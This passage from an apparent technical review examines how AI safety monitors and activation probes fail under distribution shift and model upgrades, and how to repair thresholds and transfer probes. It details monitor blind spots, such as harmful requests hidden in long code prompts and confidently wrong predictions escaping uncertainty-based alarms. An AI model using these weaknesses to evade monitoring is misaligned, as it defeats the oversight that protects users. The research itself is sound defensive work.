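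Their false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs with a small error but a high estimated error don't become more common than in the source data. This held for only about half of the shifts they tested, although the violations were mostly small, often under 1 percentage point. In their largest test on natural shifts, they trained income classifiers on 2014 data from individual US states and applied them to other states and years. The alarm detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its detections were false. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial.

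Their method assumes that the first model stays fixed. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that change with every batch. The proxy is the adapting model's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives its top class. A prediction counts as doubtful if its uncertainty is above a threshold, and as bad if its loss is above a second threshold, τ.

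The uncertainty threshold has to change as the model adapts. Tent, for example, makes all predictions more confident over time, so fewer and fewer would count as doubtful under a fixed threshold. After each model update, Schirmer and colleagues therefore run the new model on 1,000 stored, labelled source examples and choose the threshold that best separates its bad predictions from its good ones.

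Write D for the average share of stream predictions that are doubtful, F for the share that are doubtful but not bad, and M for the share that are bad but not doubtful. F₀ is the share of source predictions that are doubtful but not bad. The method assumes that, at every point in the stream,

F ≤ F₀ + M

The condition is that false flags in the stream exceed those in the source by at most the share of bad predictions that the proxy missed. It is weaker than Amoukou and colleagues' assumption, which has no M term.

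The lower bound on the running risk, R, follows in two steps. The share of bad predictions is D − F + M, which the assumption makes at least D − F₀. Each bad prediction has a loss above τ, and no loss is negative, so

R ≥ τ × (D − F₀)

Suppose τ is 0.5, the proxy flags 30% of stream predictions as doubtful, and it falsely flagged 4% of source predictions. The running risk is then at least 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.04), or 0.13. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the bound no longer includes the factor τ, and the error rate is at least 26%.

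The owner can estimate D from the unlabelled stream and F₀ from labelled source data. A confidence sequence for D and an ordinary confidence bound for F₀ then replace the label-based bound in step 3 of the original test.

### How the label-free alarm performed

Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods: Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT. They set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 20% and the tolerance at 5 percentage points of error, and used four streams:

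| Stream | Was the rise in error above the limit? | Label-free alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs, unchanged | No | Silent |
| ImageNet photographs with severe noise | Yes, immediately | Alarm in under 25 batches |
| School portraits from 1970 to 2013, model trained on 1930 to 1969 | Yes | Similarly fast alarm |
| Satellite images from 2015 to 2017, model trained on 2002 to 2014 | No, but it rose steadily | Silent |

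The results were the same for all four methods. Each ImageNet batch had 32 images, so 25 batches is 800 images. When the noise increased gradually, the label-free bound also stayed close to the one computed with labels. An adapted version of Amoukou and colleagues' bound did much worse. It raised a false alarm on unchanged photographs for CoTTA and several times failed to raise an alarm under severe noise.

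These results are good, but they come from a small number of shifts. The published curves are averages over 20 runs, so they don't show how often individual runs on harmless streams raised an alarm, or whether that rate stayed within the permitted 20%. When checked against labels, the assumption mostly held after a warm-up period. The main exception was the unadapted model under severe noise, for which the assumption failed throughout the stream.

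To test whether the alarm detects collapse, Schirmer and colleagues ran Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy photographs. After a few updates, the model gave every image the same label, and the alarm went off soon afterwards. It is surprising that a proxy based on the model's own confidence can detect this, but the stored source examples probably explain it. A model that gives every image the same label out of 1,000 is wrong about nearly all of those examples, so the best threshold marks almost every prediction as doubtful.

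If that explanation is right, the owner could detect this kind of collapse more simply by checking the adapted model's accuracy on the stored examples. For a safety monitor, the stored set should include many unsafe cases, so that a collapse to predicting "safe" produces errors. But neither check is reliable for a model that stays accurate on the source and fails only on the target.

### What the guarantee covers

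The theorem limits the chance of a false alarm, provided the assumption holds. It places no limit on the chance of missing a failure. The three invented cases below show the difference. In each, F₀ is 4% and the alarm goes off if the lower bound on the error rate is above 15%, ignoring sampling error:

| Model's behaviour | Doubtful and wrong | Doubtful but right | Confident but wrong | True error | Lower bound |
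| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubts most of its errors | 27% | 3% | 2% | 29% | 26% |
| Confidently wrong | 0% | 4% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Doubtful but right | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 26% |

In the first case, the alarm correctly goes off. In the second, the model is wrong 40% of the time and the alarm stays silent. The assumption still holds, because 4% is less than 4% + 40%, and the theorem is still true, because an error rate of 40% is at least 0%. Confident errors even make the assumption easier to satisfy, because they increase M. This is a serious gap for entropy-minimising methods like Tent.

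The third case is a false alarm. The assumption fails because 30% is more than 4% + 0%, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The proxy flags 30% of predictions in both the first and third cases, so an owner can't tell them apart without labels. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires a labelled test stream.

In experiments, Schirmer and colleagues found that their alarm also missed failures under severe noise for two methods that adapt only the network's last layer. They got a much tighter bound when they measured each input's distance from the nearest class's typical features instead of the model's uncertainty. But an owner would need labels, or a good understanding of the adaptation method, to know that uncertainty was an unsuitable proxy.

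Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested the label-free alarm on a fixed image classifier while gradually adding noise. The true risk passed the limit at step 600. A test with one label per step raised an alarm at about step 800, but the label-free alarm never went off during the experiment. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Schirmer and colleagues designed their threshold updates for models that adapt, but it shows that the delay without labels can be much longer than in their own experiments.

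### Other estimates of accuracy without labels

Several other methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. The simplest averages the model's confidence, so a mean confidence of 90% gives an estimated error of 10%. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target data, but adaptation can easily leave it miscalibrated. Schirmer and colleagues used a version of this method as a baseline. It raised a false alarm on unchanged photographs when the model was adapted with CoTTA, and it missed the harmful shift in the school portraits for every adaptation method.

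Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, estimates a model's error on target data without requiring its probabilities to be right. The owner chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source predictions below it equals the source error rate. The share of target predictions below the same threshold is the estimated target error. For example, if the source error is 10% and the least confident 10% of source predictions are below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of target predictions are below 0.7, the estimated target error is 25%.

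This assumes that the same confidence level gives the right count in both domains. Entropy minimisation can break that assumption by raising the confidence of wrong predictions above 0.7, which lowers the estimate without correcting any errors. Resetting the level on source data after each update would correct for a general rise in confidence, but not for one that affects only target inputs.

Another approach is to train two models separately and use their rate of disagreement to estimate their error rate. Schirmer and colleagues explain that the theory behind this also relies on calibration. With two classes, if each model has an error rate of e and both are wrong on a share b of inputs, they disagree on a share 2(e − b). This equals e only if b is e/2, so the models must share exactly half of their errors. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of messages and they share nine tenths of those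 errors. They disagree on only 4% of messages, so the estimated error rate is a fifth of the true one. Two monitors that learned from the same source labels and adapted to the same stream could well share most of their errors.

Amoukou and colleagues note that estimates like these come with no guarantees because they rely on correlations that don't always hold. The size of the change in the inputs is also an unreliable guide to the change in error. Cao applied a California income classifier to Washington, DC and South Dakota, where the average inputs had shifted by similar amounts. Its error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

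These estimates also can't detect a change of policy. If the owner bans betting tips but the messages stay the same, a fixed monitor's confidence and its agreement with other monitors won't change.

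## Language-model probes moved to a new model with unlabelled text

A probe scores the activations that a language model produces while processing a message, so upgrading the model can put the probe in a new domain even when the messages stay the same. The new model may use 4,096 numbers where the old one used 2,560, and even if the count is unchanged, the numbers no longer represent the same things. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth, and found that the probes did no better than chance.

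The labels usually remain usable after a model upgrade because they are attached to the messages. An owner who still has the labelled messages can run them through the new model and train a new probe. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, call this inexpensive and usually preferable to moving the old probe. Moving the old probe without labels is for owners whose labelled messages were deleted, are private or belong to another company.

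Unlike the owners in earlier sections, those owners can run any unlabelled text through both models and get two activations for the same sentence. The feature-matching methods described earlier compare only whole distributions, so a perfect match could still get every target case wrong. With pairs, each sentence's activation from one model has to be matched closely to the same sentence's activation from the other.

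### What an update does to a frozen probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and re-tested the unchanged probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases and pushed AUROC below 0.70 in about 14%.

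The drop in AUROC depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests on probes for personal information, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe. A small drop in AUROC could also come with a larger loss in detection at a strict threshold. For harmfulness probes, the median drop in AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

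New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was still in the models, but in a different direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measures this change as the angle between the old and new models' safety directions. It defines a model's safety direction as the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones.

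Duan also used unlabelled pairs to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones, then applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged cases in the repair test. A case only had to recover half of its lost AUROC to count as repaired, but recovery was often nearly complete. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair depended on correct pairing, since shuffling the pairs made the probes much worse.

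Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much larger failure in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, but they simulated the model update. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings (activations that summarise a whole comment) and then added noise to the test embeddings. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of random guessing. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. Calibration error rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the highest noise level.

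The random noise turns each embedding by about 31 degrees under their formula. They describe the turn as about 1 degree, which would make the classifier extraordinarily fragile. The formula adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the total noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, while the embedding has a length of 1. The noise also differed for every comment, so no map could undo it, whereas the updates in Duan's tests moved activations consistently enough to be reversed.

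Sahoo and colleagues report a similar collapse when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. The collapse is hard to explain, because adding the same vector should shift all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking almost unchanged. They acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates. The experiment is stronger evidence that average confidence is a poor warning sign than it is that small updates destroy probes.

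### Long prompts can defeat a probe without an upgrade

A probe can also fail on new inputs when the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on very long prompts that hid a harmful request among whole code repositories.

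| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention training, highest token score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

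Averaging fails because the harmless tokens outnumber the harmful ones. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, each token of ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A 100-token harmful request averages 5 on its own. With 900,000 tokens of code around it, the average falls to almost exactly −1, below the threshold.

Taking the highest token score finds the request but gives long harmless prompts too many chances to trigger an alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 59% of the time. Averaging over short windows worked well here as a compromise. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much.

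Aligning two models can't fix this kind of weakness, because it moves with the probe. Alpman and Altun trained probes on short prompts and tested them on documents of about 4,000 tokens that contained hidden instructions. The moved probes had an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.76, and probes trained directly on the new model reached only 0.77.

### Rotating a probe into the new model

Alpman and Altun used six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo). Each model served as the old model for each of the other five, giving 30 pairs. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt, 60% of the way through the network.

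Their main probe, the mean-shift probe, has no settings to tune. Its weights are the average activation on unsafe examples minus the average on safe ones, which is the safety direction described earlier. A message's score is the dot product of these weights with the message's activation.

To move the probe, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, through both models. Let a_i and b_i be the activations of sentence i in the old and new models, after subtracting each model's average over the 600 sentences. The orthogonal Procrustes rotation is the matrix R that minimises

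Σ ‖R a_i − b_i‖²

among matrices that preserve lengths and angles. To find it, compute the matrix Σ b_i a_iᵀ, factor it into U S Vᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and set R = U Vᵀ. Leaving out S, which holds the stretching factors, makes the map rigid. If w holds the old probe's weights, the new probe's weights are Rw, so running the moved probe costs no more than running a new one.

For example, suppose each activation is just two numbers. One neutral sentence has the activation (2, 0) in the old model and (0, 2) in the new one, and another has (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A 90-degree counterclockwise rotation maps both old activations to the new ones. The same rotation changes the old probe's weights from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). If an unsafe message has the activation (−0.8, 1.4) in the new model and a safe one has (0.1, 1.6), the old weights give them scores of 1.4 and 1.6, wrongly ranking the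 safe message as more unsafe. The rotated weights give scores of 0.8 and −0.1, which corrects the ranking.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but 600 centred sentences span at most 599, so the rotation loses any part of the probe that lies outside their span.

### How much accuracy survived

Alpman and Altun compare each moved probe with one trained on labels from the new model. The share of above-chance AUROC that a moved probe keeps is its AUROC minus 0.5, divided by the other probe's AUROC minus 0.5. The table gives medians for mean-shift probes on four core tasks, with AUROC for the first 12 pairs they tested:

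| Task | AUROC, trained on new model | AUROC, moved | Kept, first 12 pairs | Kept, 18 later pairs | Worth in target labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful or harmless request | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 19 |
| Unsafe prompt or one that only sounds unsafe | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% | 4 or fewer |
| Hard or easy maths problem | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% | 57 |
| True or false statement | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% | 21 |

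These are strong results for a method that uses no labels from the new model. On truthfulness, though, the comparison overstates how well the moved probe did, because a better kind of probe was available on the new model. The moved probe kept only 74% of the performance of logistic regression trained there. Moving a probe twice, through an intermediate model, usually added little loss, but one chain kept only 47% of what a direct move kept, so repeated upgrades could occasionally degrade a probe badly.

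The last column gives the number of labelled target examples that a probe trained from scratch needed to match the moved one. These estimates are rough, and another run gave 28, 6, 53 and 13 for the same four tasks. In both runs, 60 labels would have done about as well as the transfer on every task. Collecting those labels can still take a lot of work when unsafe messages are rare, because finding ten of them at a base rate of 1% means checking about 1,000 random messages.

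The labels in all four tasks depend only on the text. Alpman and Altun also tested sycophancy, where the label depends on the model. A prompt counts as positive if the model changes its answer to agree with the user's stated opinion. Mean-shift probes fell from an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.71, and logistic probes from 0.82 to 0.62.

To find the cause, they took prompts on which the user's opinion opposed both models' own answers. On the old model, with that model's labels, the mean-shift probe had an AUROC of 0.913. Scoring the same probe and activations against the new model's labels lowered the AUROC to 0.800, and then moving the probe to the new model lowered it only to 0.798. Nearly all of the loss came from the change in labels, because the two models made the same choice, to give in or not, on only 70% of these prompts.

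The rotation worked almost perfectly here, but the moved probe was predicting what the old model would do. Over all 300 test prompts, about two thirds of the loss came from the move itself, though this estimate is uncertain because the test used only 32 claims and four models. A monitor for a model's own behaviour, such as deception, could have the same problem, because unlabelled sentences show how the new model represents text but not when it will misbehave.

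### Better fit, worse transfer

A rotation cannot stretch or curve the activation space, so a map that can might work better. Alpman and Altun tried several such maps, using up to 20,000 SQuAD sentences. In the table, "fit" is the average cosine similarity between mapped and actual activations on held-out sentences, where 1 means that they point the same way. AUROC is for mean-shift probes over the four core tasks.

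| Map | Fit, 600 sentences | AUROC, 600 | Fit, 20,000 sentences | AUROC, 20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Procrustes rotation | 0.60 | 0.878 | 0.65 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression (linear, can stretch) | 0.71 | 0.846 | 0.80 | 0.870 |
| Rotation plus a small neural network | 0.66 | 0.853 | 0.77 | 0.868 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.812 | 0.79 | 0.849 |
| Kernel ridge regression (curved) | 0.71 | 0.827 | 0.81 | 0.875 |

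Every flexible map fitted the sentences better than the rotation did but transferred the probes less well. More data narrowed the gap in AUROC without closing it. An owner who chose the map by its fit to unlabelled text would therefore have chosen a flexible map over the rotation, which worked better.

This is because fitting neutral text puts little weight on the directions in which neutral text barely varies. The quarter of directions with the most variance held 97.3% of the variance in the SQuAD activations. When a low-variance direction is hard to predict, ridge regression shrinks its predictions toward the average, which gives a smaller squared error than passing on a noisy value. In these tests, it scaled values in the highest-variance quarter of directions by about 0.88 and those in the lowest quarter by about 0.12.

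Suppose safe and unsafe messages differ by 1 unit, on average, in each of two directions. Within each class, the standard deviation is 3 units in one direction and 0.3 in the other. A mean-shift probe adds the two values, so the average gap between the classes is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.0. Ridge shrinkage in the map halves the gap to 1.0 but reduces the standard deviation only to 2.6. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.61. The map removes most of the signal in the low-variance direction, where the classes are better separated, because keeping that direction barely reduces the map's error on neutral text.

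Alpman and Altun checked this by comparing each moved probe's direction with that of a probe trained on the new model. With 20,000 sentences, the average cosine similarity was 0.43 for the rotation and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other maps. However, the explanation doesn't predict the size of the loss very well. Maths probes had 39.6% of their weight (measured by squared length) outside the highest-variance quarter, compared with 19.6% for truthfulness probes. But with 600 sentences, ridge regression reduced AUROC by less for the maths probes (0.014) than for the truthfulness probes (0.060).

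Probes can also rely too much on low-variance directions. Logistic regression gives these directions extra weight because they separate the training examples cleanly, but they match poorly between models and are hard to estimate from a few hundred examples. On the unsafe-sounding prompts, moved logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for mean-shift probes. In a related test on truthfulness, researchers used another probe that favours low-variance directions. When they trained it on 300 old-model examples instead of 30, its AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89 on a model with its own labels but fell from 0.72 to 0.62 when the probe was moved. The probe that works best on the old model can therefore work poorly on the new one.

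The choice of sentences also matters. Using 600 unlabelled prompts from each task's own domain instead of SQuAD raised the rotation's average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.902. AUROC rose much more, from 0.781 to 0.914, on a prompt-injection test whose examples differed from the probe's training data. A mixture of prose, code, dialogue and non-English text achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.887 on the same test.

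Flexible maps may also work well when they are fitted on text from the right domain. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) fitted ridge maps on about 21,000 unlabelled texts from the tasks themselves. The moved safety probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97, often as good as new probes trained on 500 target labels. Ridge regression did much better here than in Alpman and Altun's tests, probably because toxic and harmless messages vary along the directions that a toxicity probe uses, so a map that ignored those directions would fit badly. Alpman and Altun also found some evidence for this. They used ridge regression to predict the old probe's score directly from the new activations. It did worse than the rotation with SQuAD sentences (0.850 against 0.878) but equally well with text from the task domain (0.903 against 0.902).

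### A 5% false-alarm threshold that gave 31%

The moved probe also needs a threshold, because its scores can have a different scale and average on the new model. Alpman and Altun first set one so that 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset raised an alarm. That threshold gave a false-alarm rate of 31% on the safe prompts in the XSTest test set. These prompts sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

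Transfer caused little of the high false-alarm rate, since probes trained directly on the new model had a rate of 27% when their thresholds came from the same prompt-injection data. The main problem was that harmless prompts about killing things score higher than ordinary harmless prompts. If 1% of traffic is unsafe and the rest resembles XSTest's safe prompts, then at a false-alarm rate of 31%, only about 3% of alarms would be correct even if the probe caught every unsafe message.

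The researchers fixed the threshold by setting it on a random half of XSTest's own 250 safe prompts. They tested it on the other half and repeated this 100 times. The median false-alarm rate was 5.0%, and the probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86.0% for a probe trained on the new model. Because each threshold was set on only 125 prompts, results varied between splits, and about one split in twenty had a false-alarm rate above 10%.

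A false-alarm rate near 5% doesn't show that the probe works, because even random scores will give about 5% if the prompts used to set the threshold come from the same source as the test prompts. The share of unsafe prompts caught distinguishes good probes from bad ones, and measuring it requires labelled unsafe examples. After the fix, moved logistic probes also had a false-alarm rate of about 5% but caught only 50.7% of unsafe prompts.

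The fix also uses a kind of label, since someone has to know that the 125 prompts are safe. Suppose an owner instead sets the threshold to flag 5% of 1,000 unchecked messages, and the probe scores every unsafe message above every safe one. If 100 of the messages are unsafe, the threshold catches 50 and misses the other 50. If only 10 are unsafe, it catches all 10 and also flags 40 of the 990 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%. Unchecked traffic can therefore be good enough if the owner knows that unsafe messages are very rare.

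Shire and Kim's stored harmless prompts, described earlier, were enough to restore a threshold after a model update because the kind of prompt had not changed. When the kind of prompt also changes, the owner needs safe examples of the new kind or must reweight the old ones.

### Distances to shared examples instead of a rotation

Bakker and Louizos transfer probes without fitting a map. They choose a few hundred texts, called anchors, and describe each message by the angle between its activation and each anchor's activation. They hope that a message 30 degrees from one anchor and 80 degrees from another in the old model will have similar angles in the new one, even though the activations themselves are completely different. A probe trained on these angles can then run on any model that has processed the same anchors. They use activations from all layers together, so they don't have to match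 layers between the two models.

Their safety test has a different kind of label from Alpman and Altun's core tasks. Each model wrote its own replies to a set of prompts, a separate classifier labelled the replies safe or unsafe, and the probe had to predict those labels from the model's activations. In a maths test, the probe had to predict early in a solution whether the model's final answer would be right. The safety tests used a group of six models. The maths test used a different group of four, which already included OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The table gives AUROC for probes trained on the new model, for probes moved within the group, and for probes moved to newer models outside it:

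| Test | Trained on new model | Moved within group | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Correct maths answer | 0.818 | 0.780 | in group | in group | 0.524 |

Within each group, the moved probes kept about 85% of above-chance AUROC on the safety tests and 88% on maths. These figures are for the best of several old probes, which Bakker and Louizos chose by testing each on the other labelled models in the group. Probes for a model's own behaviour can therefore move fairly well, in contrast to the sycophancy result. The difference may be because models tend to find the same maths problems hard but often differ in when they give in to a user.

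The results for newer models are less encouraging. The BeaverTails figures are very noisy because these models gave unsafe replies to only 1.0% to 4.8% of prompts, or about 2 to 10 in a test set of 200. The maths failure on GPT-OSS is clearer, because the moved probe was close to guessing even though the information was there. A probe trained on that model's own labels had an AUROC of about 0.785. The same thing happened on a truthfulness test with Llama-3.2-3B, where probes from every other model did little better than chance. Without labels, an owner would have had no direct way to tell these cases from the successful ones.

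Alpman and Altun ran the anchor method on their own four tasks, where it did much worse than the rotation. With logistic probes, the median AUROC was 0.712 for anchors and 0.820 for the rotation. On XSTest, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the anchor version caught only 6.2% of unsafe prompts. These results probably understate how well the method can work, because Alpman and Altun used SQuAD sentences as anchors, while Bakker and Louizos took theirs from each task's own data and could choose among several old probes. But the rotation also used only SQuAD sentences, so it seems the safer choice for an owner with no text from the new domain.

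Probes are hardest to move when the model and the kind of message both change. Bakker and Louizos moved probes to another model and from BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, to Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations. AUROC was 0.651, versus 0.796 in the opposite direction. The real conversations were further from their nearest anchors than the curated prompts were. A probe's owner can measure that distance without labels. A large distance is a reason to distrust the moved probe, but a small one doesn't show that the probe is right.

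## Resetting the thresholds of chat-safety classifiers after a shift

The moved probes often ranked messages well but had a badly placed threshold. In this problem, called calibration shift, unsafe messages still score above safe ones, but a given score no longer corresponds to the same probability that a message is unsafe. The owner can keep the classifier and change only the threshold, but it is hard to find the right threshold without labels.

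A chat monitor's threshold often becomes unreliable when the kind of prompt changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Using 200 harmless prompts from a curated set of instructions, they set its threshold to flag 5% of such prompts. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar problem with a detector for hidden backdoors. The detector still had an AUROC of 0.874 on news summaries, a harder task, but the normal level of its signal differed so much between tasks that a threshold set on one could be badly wrong on another.

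Even a very strict threshold can produce many false alarms after a shift. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guardrail for AI agents raised no alarms on the 192 legitimate replies used to set its threshold. When the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of another's. Zero alarms in 192 replies puts the original false-alarm rate below about 1.6% with 95% confidence, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. For the first model, the strict threshold also cut correct detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

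### Temperature scaling

The usual way to repair a classifier's probabilities is to divide its raw score by a constant, the temperature. If z is the log-odds that a message is unsafe, the new probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

When z = 2, a temperature T of 1 gives a probability of 0.88, and a T of 2 gives 0.73. The owner chooses the T that best fits some labelled messages. Scaling never changes the order of the scores or moves a score across 0.5.

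Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all of them overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but did not change the misses or false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after scaling.

Hu fitted and tested the temperatures on the same mix of benchmarks. A temperature fitted on the source domain may barely reduce calibration error on a new one. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) moved blood-image classifiers to a different scanner, and calibration error rose from 0.4% to 34.8%. The temperature fitted on the original scanner's data was close to 1, because the probabilities there needed almost no correction, so it lowered the error on the new scanner only to 31.5%. A temperature fitted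 on labels from the new scanner lowered it to 7.0%.

Temperature scaling can also make things worse. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one set of chest X-rays and applied them to another. The temperatures were below 1, which makes a model more confident. Average calibration improved slightly at best, while confidence in wrong predictions rose for every combination of model and disease tested.

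Unlabelled target data don't solve this, because the right temperature depends on how often the model is correct. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that methods for calibrating an adapted model estimate its target accuracy from labelled source data. Accuracy usually remains higher on the source even after adaptation, so the estimate is usually too high. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 95% in both domains but is 95% accurate on the source and 80% accurate on the target. Matching its average confidence to its source accuracy would leave that confidence at 95%. Liu and colleagues note that owners of chat classifiers may have no suitable labelled set for messages from live users.

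### Correcting for a new base rate

As explained earlier, an owner can estimate a new base rate from the alarm rate if nothing else has changed. Suppose a monitor had a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate in source tests, and now flags 13.5% of traffic. If π is the new base rate, then

0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.135

which gives π = 10%. Bayes' rule then corrects the probabilities. If half of the source messages were unsafe, the correction divides the monitor's odds by nine, which turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.50. An alarm threshold of 0.5 on the corrected probability is therefore a threshold of 0.90 on the old score.

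But if the miss rate has risen to 50%, the equation becomes 0.50π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.135, and the base rate is about 19%. The table shows this case and one in which the false-alarm rate has risen, for 100,000 messages:

| What changed | Base rate | Unsafe caught | Unsafe missed | False alarms | Total alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate only | 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
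| Miss rate is now 50% | 18.9% | 9,444 | 9,444 | 4,056 | 13,500 |
| False-alarm rate is now 9.5% | 5% | 4,500 | 500 | 9,000 | 13,500 |

The second monitor misses more than nine times as many unsafe messages as the first, but the owner gets the same number of alarms from both.

Looking at the full distribution of scores may not help either. Suppose the second case contains 10,000 unsafe messages of a familiar kind and 8,889 that use new slang and score exactly like safe messages. The monitor misses 10% of the familiar messages and 95% of the slang ones, or 50% of all unsafe messages. The distribution of scores is the same as in the first case, because the slang messages look like 8,889 extra safe ones. Ying and colleagues point out the same weakness in the standard correction, which gives wrong probabilities when the target contains a group that was missing from the source.

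### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the classifier being good. Instead of one label, it gives each message a set of labels that should contain the true one, for example, 90% of the time. It has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled messages that the classifier did not train on.
2. Score each message as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label, so a high score means a bad prediction.
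3. Choose an error rate α. With n messages, let q be the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up.
4. For each new message, keep every label whose score would be at most q.

With 99 calibration messages and α = 10%, q is the 90th-lowest score. Suppose q is 0.6. If a new message has an unsafe probability of 0.8, the label "unsafe" scores 0.2 and "safe" scores 0.8, so the set contains only "unsafe". If the probability is 0.5, both labels score 0.5, so the set contains both and the owner can send the message to a reviewer.

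The guarantee holds because a new message from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the calibration messages. Its true label therefore has a 90% chance of scoring among the lowest 90. But the 90% is an average over all messages, so if unsafe messages are rare, the sets can be wrong about every one of them. To prevent this, the owner can calibrate unsafe messages separately, given enough labelled examples of them.

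After a shift, new messages no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for this by weighting each calibration score by q(x)/p(x), the ratio of target to source density used earlier for reweighting.

For example, suppose 80% of source messages are short and 20% are long, while the target has the opposite proportions. Short messages get a weight of 0.25 and long ones a weight of 4. With the old threshold, the sets exclude the true label for 5% of short messages and 30% of long ones, so the error rate is 10% on the source but 25% on the target. The weighted error on the calibration data is also 25%, so the method raises the threshold until that error falls to 10%. It also adds the new message's weight at an infinitely high score, which raises the threshold slightly more.

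An owner can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish source messages from target messages. If the training set has equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds that a message comes from the target estimate the density ratio. This requires no safety labels from the target, but the guarantee holds only under covariate shift with overlap, which means that the target contains no new kinds of message and the labelling hasn't changed.

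Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. The task was to predict a range for each noise level, with a target of 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the ranges should contain the true value. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after one. The true weights restored coverage to 90.8%, and estimated weights gave 91.0%. The weights were easy to estimate here because each measurement had only five input variables and the researchers had created the shift with a simple formula.

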